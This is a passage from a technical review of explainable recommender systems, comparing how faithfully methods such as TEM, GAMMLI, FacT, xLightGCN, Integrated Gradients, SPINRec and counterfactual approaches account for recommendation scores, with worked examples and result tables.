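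reward = 1 / (1 + |predicted rating − actual rating|)

In one example, a person gave a café 5 stars and RecPIE predicted 4.83. The formula gives 0.85 for that prediction and would give 0.52 for a prediction of 4.09. On Google Maps data, RecPIE's typical error (root mean squared error) was 3.3% lower than that of the best of 21 rival methods.

Wang, Li and Chen distinguish this usefulness from plausibility and faithfulness, and acknowledge that optimizing it guarantees neither. A text can improve predictions for reasons unrelated to its content. For example, the recommender receives the sentences as lists of numbers, so if the language model writes more warmly about places that most people like, the warmth alone could improve predictions. Conversely, a complete table of TEM's contributions would explain the score faithfully without making any prediction more accurate.

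Their user study measured how plausible the explanations seemed. Its 566 participants imagined having visited ten given places and chose the most informative of five explanations for visiting another. They picked RecPIE's 61.5% of the time and the runner-up's 16.6%. As the researchers point out, this shows how well an explanation seems to fit a given history, not whether it captures anyone's real motives. They also report tests suggesting that the texts contain information relevant to the model's predictions, but this is weaker than showing that the stated reason determined a prediction. They use attention weights to show how much the texts influence a rating, which raises the problem discussed in earlier sections. Even by that measure, the two texts receive only about 39% of the recommender's attention.

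### Correcting TEM

Showing people rules is useful partly because they could then object to them. Wang and colleagues say an advantage of TEM is that if a user dislikes the reasons for a recommendation, the site can change the attention weights of the rules concerned and rank the items again without retraining the model. They demonstrate this with the profile of a second London user, whose main travel style is "Urban Explorer". They suppose she now wants gardens suitable for a nature lover, so they raise the weights of rules that combine the user style "Nature Lover" with the attraction attribute "Garden".

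| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | London Fields Park | London Fields Park |
| 2 | Old Compton Street | Greenwich Foot Tunnel |
| 3 | The Mall | Covent Garden |
| 4 | West End | Kensington Gardens |
| 5 | Millennium Bridge | West End |

Three of the five places are new, so the edit clearly had an effect, though it is less clear whether it had the desired one. Kensington Gardens is a good answer to the request, but Covent Garden is mainly a district of shops and theatres, and the Greenwich Foot Tunnel runs under the Thames. If the edit changed only the garden rules, the data must list the tunnel or the West End as a garden. Otherwise neither score would have changed, and the tunnel could not have overtaken the West End.

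No user took part in this. Wang and colleagues invented the wish, found the matching rules and chose the new weights themselves, and they call this "simulated scrutability". A real user would have had trouble finding the right rules, because the explanation for Old Compton Street shows rules that apply to that street, and these are unlikely to mention gardens. The right rules also apply only to people whose profile includes "Nature Lover". If hers did not, the site would have had to change it first.

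Even with the right rule, the edit changes only the cross-feature term and leaves the intercept, the linear terms and the collaborative term as they were. In the earlier example, items A and B scored 1.2 and 0.4. The other three parts of B's score add up to −0.7, so its cross-feature term would have to rise from 1.1 to more than 1.9 for B to overtake A. If the weights still have to add up to 1, the term can't exceed the largest output value among B's leaves. If that value is 1.8, no change to B's weights would put it above A. The published lists contain no scores, so readers can't tell whether London Fields Park stayed first because it suits a nature lover or because its collaborative term was too large for the edit to overcome.

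If the weights don't have to add up to 1, the limit no longer applies, but the demonstration proves less, because any rule with a positive output value can push an item to first place if its weight is large enough. Wang and colleagues don't report how large the increase was or whether they adjusted the other weights.

An edit can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose a user likes the rule of leaf 1, which has the highest weight for item A, and asks for more places like that. The site raises the weight from 0.6 to 0.8 and shrinks the other two in proportion, to 0.15 and 0.05. Because leaf 1 has a negative output value, the cross-feature term falls from 0.70 to 0.10, and A moves down the list. To prevent this, the site would have to check how the edit changes the score before applying it.

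A proper test would give people a goal, such as finding quiet gardens, and let them adjust the rules themselves. It should compare their results with those from an ordinary garden filter, which is easier to understand and would have kept the foot tunnel off the list unless the data class it as a garden.

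## Which methods account for more of the score?

Choosing TEM's rules more carefully or editing their weights still leaves its collaborative term unexplained. Other methods account for more of a recommender's score. Some are models designed to be readable, and others split up the score of a trained model. It helps to compare them by whether the parts add up to the score, whether a user could recognize what each part refers to, and whether anyone has measured the explanation's faithfulness. TEM's four parts add up to its score, but the collaborative term would mean nothing to a user, and there seems to be no published test of how faithful TEM's explanations are.

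### Fitting the attributes first

GAMMLI, the additive recommender of Guo and colleagues, also has a collaborative term, but it gives the attributes first claim on the data. Its score is

score = μ + Σ f(user attribute) + Σ g(item attribute) + Σ h(user attribute, item attribute) + u · v

where μ is a constant and u · v is the product of a user embedding and an item embedding. Each f, g and h is a small neural network with only one or two inputs, so its whole behaviour fits in a line graph or a heat map. Training has three stages:

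1. Fit the effects of single attributes and drop the unimportant ones.
2. Fit the pairs to the errors that remain, again dropping the unimportant ones, and fine-tune both kinds of effect together.
3. Fit the embeddings to whatever error is still left.

Every attribute effect must also average zero, so a constant amount can't move between a pair and a single attribute as it can in TEM. For university admissions, the variation in the model's predictions splits like this:

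| Part | Share |
|---|---|
| University's rank | 26.4% |
| Student's grade average | 9.2% |
| Public or private university | 6.1% |
| Student's major | 3.4% |
| Verbal test score and university's rank | 9.5% |
| Major and university's rank | 3.8% |
| Collaborative term | 41.5% |

A student who asks why one university ranked above another learns less from this explanation than the table implies. As in TEM, the effects of single attributes can't make her list differ from another student's. Only the two pairs and the collaborative term can, and the collaborative term makes up about three quarters of their combined share.

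Some of that 41.5% probably still comes from attributes. Guo and colleagues group students by their attributes and pull each embedding towards its group's average. Two of the groups differ mainly in undergraduate college, which has little effect in GAMMLI's readable part. Boosted trees, which have no embeddings, also predicted admissions better than GAMMLI, with an AUC of 0.778 against 0.749. The collaborative term may therefore be capturing the effects of combinations of three or more attributes, which the readable part can't represent.

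On MovieLens film ratings, GAMMLI's typical error was 0.919 stars, 7% more than the 0.858 of the best rival, a deep factorization machine. On data from a bank, GAMMLI was the most accurate model. Guo and colleagues report an error of 1.137 for plain matrix factorization on the films, but Shulman and Wolf got 0.868 on the same dataset with the same software library. Plain matrix factorization is therefore probably more accurate than GAMMLI on these films.

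### Tying the embeddings to rules

FacT, a recommender by Tao and colleagues, is meant to make the embeddings themselves explainable. It builds one decision tree for users and another for items. Both trees test features that people mention in reviews, such as burgers or cleanliness. The user tree tests how often a user mentions a feature, whether in praise or complaint, and the item tree tests how many more positive than negative mentions of a feature an item has. Each test has a third branch for users or items with no mentions of the feature.

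Each node of a tree corrects the embedding of the node above it, so a user's embedding is the sum of the corrections along a path. FacT chooses each test to reduce the recommendation error and alternates between the two trees until the error stabilizes. Its explanations use the features that appear on both paths, as in "its excellent burgers match your taste".

Tao and colleagues consider the explanations' fidelity guaranteed by this design. That is true only of the part of the embedding that comes from the tree, because FacT also adds a personal correction for each individual user and item at the leaves. Here is an invented case with embeddings of two entries:

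| | From the tree | Personal correction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | (0.9, 0.2) | (−0.1, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| Item | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.4) | (1.2, 0.9) |

The full score is 1.68, of which the parts from the trees alone give 1.00. The other 0.68 depends on the personal corrections, which no rule describes. Tao and colleagues don't report how large this part is in practice. The rules explain even the 1.00 only partly, since they show how the user and the item got their embeddings but not why the product of the two is high.

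Using rules does not visibly reduce FacT's accuracy. Its NDCG@10 was 0.148 on Amazon and 0.150 on Yelp, compared with 0.135 and 0.138 for the best competing method. Several of the other competing methods did not have the reviews to learn from, so their lower scores are weak evidence about how using rules affects accuracy.

### One small tree for each user

Shulman and Wolf's recommender accounts for the whole score in readable terms. Neural networks trained on many users take one person's ratings and build a decision tree for that person, in which each test uses a single attribute. A film's predicted rating is the value at the leaf it reaches, with nothing added. A user who has seen her tree can work out the prediction for any film, which neither TEM nor FacT allows.

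During training, each film goes down both branches of every test in different proportions, and the prediction averages all the leaves. The readable version sends the film down one branch only. This makes it less accurate:

| Typical error | MovieLens 100K | MovieLens 1M | Jester (jokes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user trees, one branch | 0.970 | 0.916 | 4.131 |
| Per-user trees, both branches | 0.947 | 0.876 | 4.001 |
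| Matrix factorization (SVD) | 0.953 | 0.868 | 4.073 |
| Best published method | 0.905 | 0.832 | |

On the larger film dataset, the readable tree does about 10% worse than the best method. The gap could be much larger for ranking. A tree with three levels of tests has eight leaves, so it can give only eight different ratings to 3,706 films, and on average more than 400 films share each rating. The tree can't explain why one of these films ranks above the others, because it rates them all the same.

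The attributes also include a film's average rating and how many people rated it. For users with few ratings, the trees often test only the average rating. The explanation "You will like this because most people did" is readable and true of the model, but it summarizes other people's choices without describing the film. Some trees gave higher predictions to films that others disliked, and for these contrarian users the method was more accurate than an improved matrix factorization.

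The tree doesn't show how the networks chose its tests and leaf values. Replacing the learned leaf values with the user's own average in each leaf raised the error on the smaller film dataset from 0.970 to 1.063, so these values depend considerably on what the networks learned from other people.

### Splitting the score of a trained model

For a linear model, an exact split after training is simple. Johnson and Cohen (2026), in *xLightGCN*, do this for LightGCN, a widely used recommender that treats users and items as a network, with a link for each recorded choice. LightGCN gives everyone a starting embedding and then mixes in the embeddings of their neighbours several times. Since it only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, a user's final embedding is a weighted sum of the starting embeddings of nearby users and items. The contribution of each neighbour is

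contribution = weight × (neighbour's starting embedding · item's final embedding)

and these contributions add up to the score. The same calculation from the item's side gives a second complete split. An explanation keeps the largest contributions on each side, recomputes the score from them and reports the difference. In the published example from Gowalla, a site where people record the places they visit, the score was 1.915. The 15 largest contributors from each side gave 1.325, or 69%, and the remaining 0.590 appears openly as unexplained.

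Johnson and Cohen describe the 69% figure as fidelity, but it measures coverage. Removing a neighbour from the network would have a different effect from subtracting its contribution, because other people's embeddings may have reached the user through that neighbour. The parts are also hard to show to anyone, because up to 30 users and places is a long list and a site can hardly tell a customer that another customer is the reason for a recommendation.

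Most recommenders are not linear, so they have no fixed weights to read off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients for such models. One chooses a baseline input, moves from it to the actual input in a straight line, and keeps track of how fast the output changes with each feature:

contributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

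Here F is the model, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope between the baseline and the input. The contributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score. Usually, 20 to 300 slope calculations are enough to approximate the contributions.

Using only the slope at the actual input could miss a feature completely. If a score rises with a person's first museum visit and then stays flat, the slope at two visits is zero, even though museum visits produced the whole rise.

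Adding up correctly doesn't make the split unique. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. Suppose a toy recommender scores a guidebook by the smaller of a user's museum visits and park visits, and the user has made one museum visit and three park visits. The score is 1. These three baselines all have a score of 0:

| Baseline (museums, parks) | Contribution of museums | Contribution of parks | Sum |
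|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

From (0, 0), the number of museums is smaller all along the line, so museums get all the credit. From (1, 0), the number of museums never changes, so museums get none. From (2, 0), the score rises with the number of parks to 1.5 halfway along, then falls with the number of museums to 1. All three answers are correct for their baselines. For the baseline (0, 0), the Shapley value instead splits the credit equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either method here is somewhat subjective. They had argued that the straight line makes their method unique, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples, and derive the method from different requirements.

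The baseline also matters in trained networks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs. The method's result on a measure of explanation quality rose from 0.16 with an all-zero image as the baseline to 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. One cause may be that the line from an all-zero input passes through inputs unlike any in the training data. Nothing constrains the slopes at such inputs, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. In a recommender, for example, the line passes through inputs that represent users who have watched 30% of each of their films.

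Integrated Gradients would not work on the attributes that enter TEM's trees. A tree's output changes only at thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the contributions would not add up to the change in score from the baseline. One could apply the method to the part of the model after the trees, but that would again give contributions for whole rules rather than individual attributes.

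### Other users as baselines

The obvious baseline for a recommender is a user with no history. In *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026) object that such a user is unrealistic. They also object that this baseline gives no credit to items the user never chose, because those items are zero at both ends of the path from the baseline to the user's actual history. But a model's score may well depend on such items, for example when a keen film-watcher has skipped every horror film.

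Their method, SPINRec, takes the histories of about ten real users as baselines and computes a set of contributions from each. It then runs the recommender with the most important items removed or added, and keeps whichever set does best in this test. They applied it to matrix factorization, a variational autoencoder (which compresses a history into a few numbers and reconstructs it) and neural collaborative filtering (which combines matrix factorization with a deep network), on films, music and Pinterest images. The table shows how often the top film stayed in the top five after they removed its most important past films, and how much of its predicted score was left:

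| Recommender | Method | In top five, 2 removed | In top five, 4 removed | Score left, 4 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | Plain path integration | 98.0% | 91.6% | 94.4% |
| | SPINRec | 97.5% | 91.1% | 94.4% |
| Variational autoencoder | Plain path integration | 92.2% | 77.0% | 70.1% |
| | SPINRec | 90.3% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | Plain path integration | 89.3% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
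| | SPINRec | 86.4% | 63.7% | 86.3% |

SPINRec did at least as well as every other method in these film tests, including ACCENT, the influence-based method of Tran and colleagues. Realistic baselines helped least with matrix factorization, perhaps because the slopes of a nearly linear model barely depend on the path.

The comparison favours SPINRec somewhat, because it produces about ten candidate explanations and keeps the one that passes a removal test, and the final evaluation also consists of removal tests. In one test, its results improved as the number of sampled baselines rose to about ten, so part of its advantage probably comes from having several candidates to choose from. The comparison with plain path integration can't show how much, because that method lacks both the realistic baselines and the choice. Choosing among candidates doesn't make the final explanation less faithful,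 since a site could do the same for each user.

The more important result may be that even the best explanations cover little of the score. With matrix factorization, removing the four most important films left 94% of the score. A message naming those four films would rank the reasons faithfully but omit most of them. Short explanations did better on Yahoo's music data, where removing four items pushed the recommendation out of the top five in about half of cases.

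SPINRec's amounts also explain how a user's score differs from that of one other user, chosen as the baseline. If the baseline user is a fan of westerns, the amounts account for the difference between the two users' scores for *The Lion King*. Another user's explanation may use a different baseline, so the amounts in the two explanations can't be compared.

### What would reverse the ranking

Counterfactual explanations like ACCENT's identify past choices whose removal would change the recommendation, rather than dividing up the score. Suppose two films score 1.50 and 1.49, and one past choice adds 0.02 to the first film's score and nothing to the second's. Removing that choice reverses the order, so it is a valid counterfactual explanation, although it accounts for about 1% of the first film's score.

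In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) use this approach to explain why one item ranks above another. They train a network to score each past choice by how much it favours the first item over the second. They then remove the highest-scoring choices, a tenth of the user's history at a time, until the order reverses. In their example, *Alien* would have ranked below *Braveheart* if the user had not liked *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil*.

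On MovieLens, the best method reversed 80% of the pairs for matrix factorization by removing an average of 24 films, and 92% for a variational autoencoder by removing an average of 21. Both averages are much higher than the three films that make a good explanation, and they exclude the pairs that the method could not reverse. On the music data, removing seven to nine items was enough.

Many of the removed items are popular ones. When Varasteh and colleagues excluded the most popular 15% of items from the explanations, the share of music pairs they could reverse fell from 87% to 24% for matrix factorization, and from 81% to 26% for the autoencoder. They doubt that users would find it helpful to hear what would have happened if they had never seen *Star Wars* or *Titanic*. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) addresses this concern by looking for changes that are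 also likely to occur.

Hasami and Mansoury (2025), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, studied the same problem in ACCENT. ACCENT picks items by their influence on the model, and popular items tend to have more influence because they appear in more training examples. To counter this, Hasami and Mansoury have a language model describe a user's taste from the whole history. They then drop the item whose absence changes this description most, repeat this up to five times, and run ACCENT on the remaining items.

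They tested this on the 250 users with the most niche tastes and the 250 with the most mainstream tastes in each of two datasets. On MovieLens, the films in the explanations became closer in popularity to those in the users' histories. The average squared gap fell from 0.012 to 0.008 for niche users and from 0.017 to 0.014 for mainstream users, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. On Amazon video games, one of the two measures got worse for niche users, from 3.83 to 9.13, although the paper concludes that the method never does harm. ACCENT found no explanation for 21% of MovieLens users, up from 15%.

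Explanations that favour popular items can still be correct. A blockbuster that someone watched with friends can be the real cause of a recommendation, just as an accidental click can, and filtering it out would hide that. Not all explanation methods favour popular items, though. Pandey and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.15 to 0.11) between an item's popularity and its importance for any of the methods that did well in their benchmark.

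### From past choices to attributes

| Method | Do the parts add up to the score? | What the parts refer to | Evidence of faithfulness | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMLI | Yes | Attributes, pairs of attributes and a collaborative term | Exact sum, no removal test | The meaning of the collaborative term |
| FacT | Only with the personal corrections | Features from reviews | Users' opinions | The personal corrections, and why two embeddings match |
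| Per-user trees | Yes, one leaf gives all of it | Attributes, including average rating | The tree is the model | How the networks wrote the tree |
| xLightGCN | Yes, if it shows every neighbour | Other users and items | Exact sum, no removal test | Small contributors and all attributes |
| Integrated Gradients | To the difference from a baseline | The model's inputs, such as past choices | Good results in removal tests | Why this baseline |
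| SPINRec | To the difference from another user's score | Past choices and items not chosen | Best results in its removal tests | Most of the score, if the list is short |
| Counterfactual sets | No | Past choices | Rerunning or retraining the model | The size of each contribution |

The methods with the best evidence from removal tests mostly explain a score by the user's past choices. They could not directly explain TEM's collaborative term, because TEM learns a separate embedding for each user ID. Past visits affect that embedding only during training, so the input contains no visits to remove. Measuring a visit's effect would require retraining the model without it, estimating its influence as ACCENT does, or using a recommender that computes the user's embedding from their history.

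Suppose such a recommender also gives item A a collaborative term of 1.4, made up of 0.9 from a visit to the National Theatre, 0.7 from the Camden Street Art Tours and −0.2 from all other visits. The site can now account for the whole 1.4, and a traveller can understand "because you went to the National Theatre". But the theatre is a concrete building by the river with plays, bars and a view, and the 0.9 doesn't show which of these mattered. The site could print the tags that the theatre shares with item A, but that would be a guess about the model. The collaborative term uses only the record of who went where, so it would still be 1.4 if someone deleted every tag.
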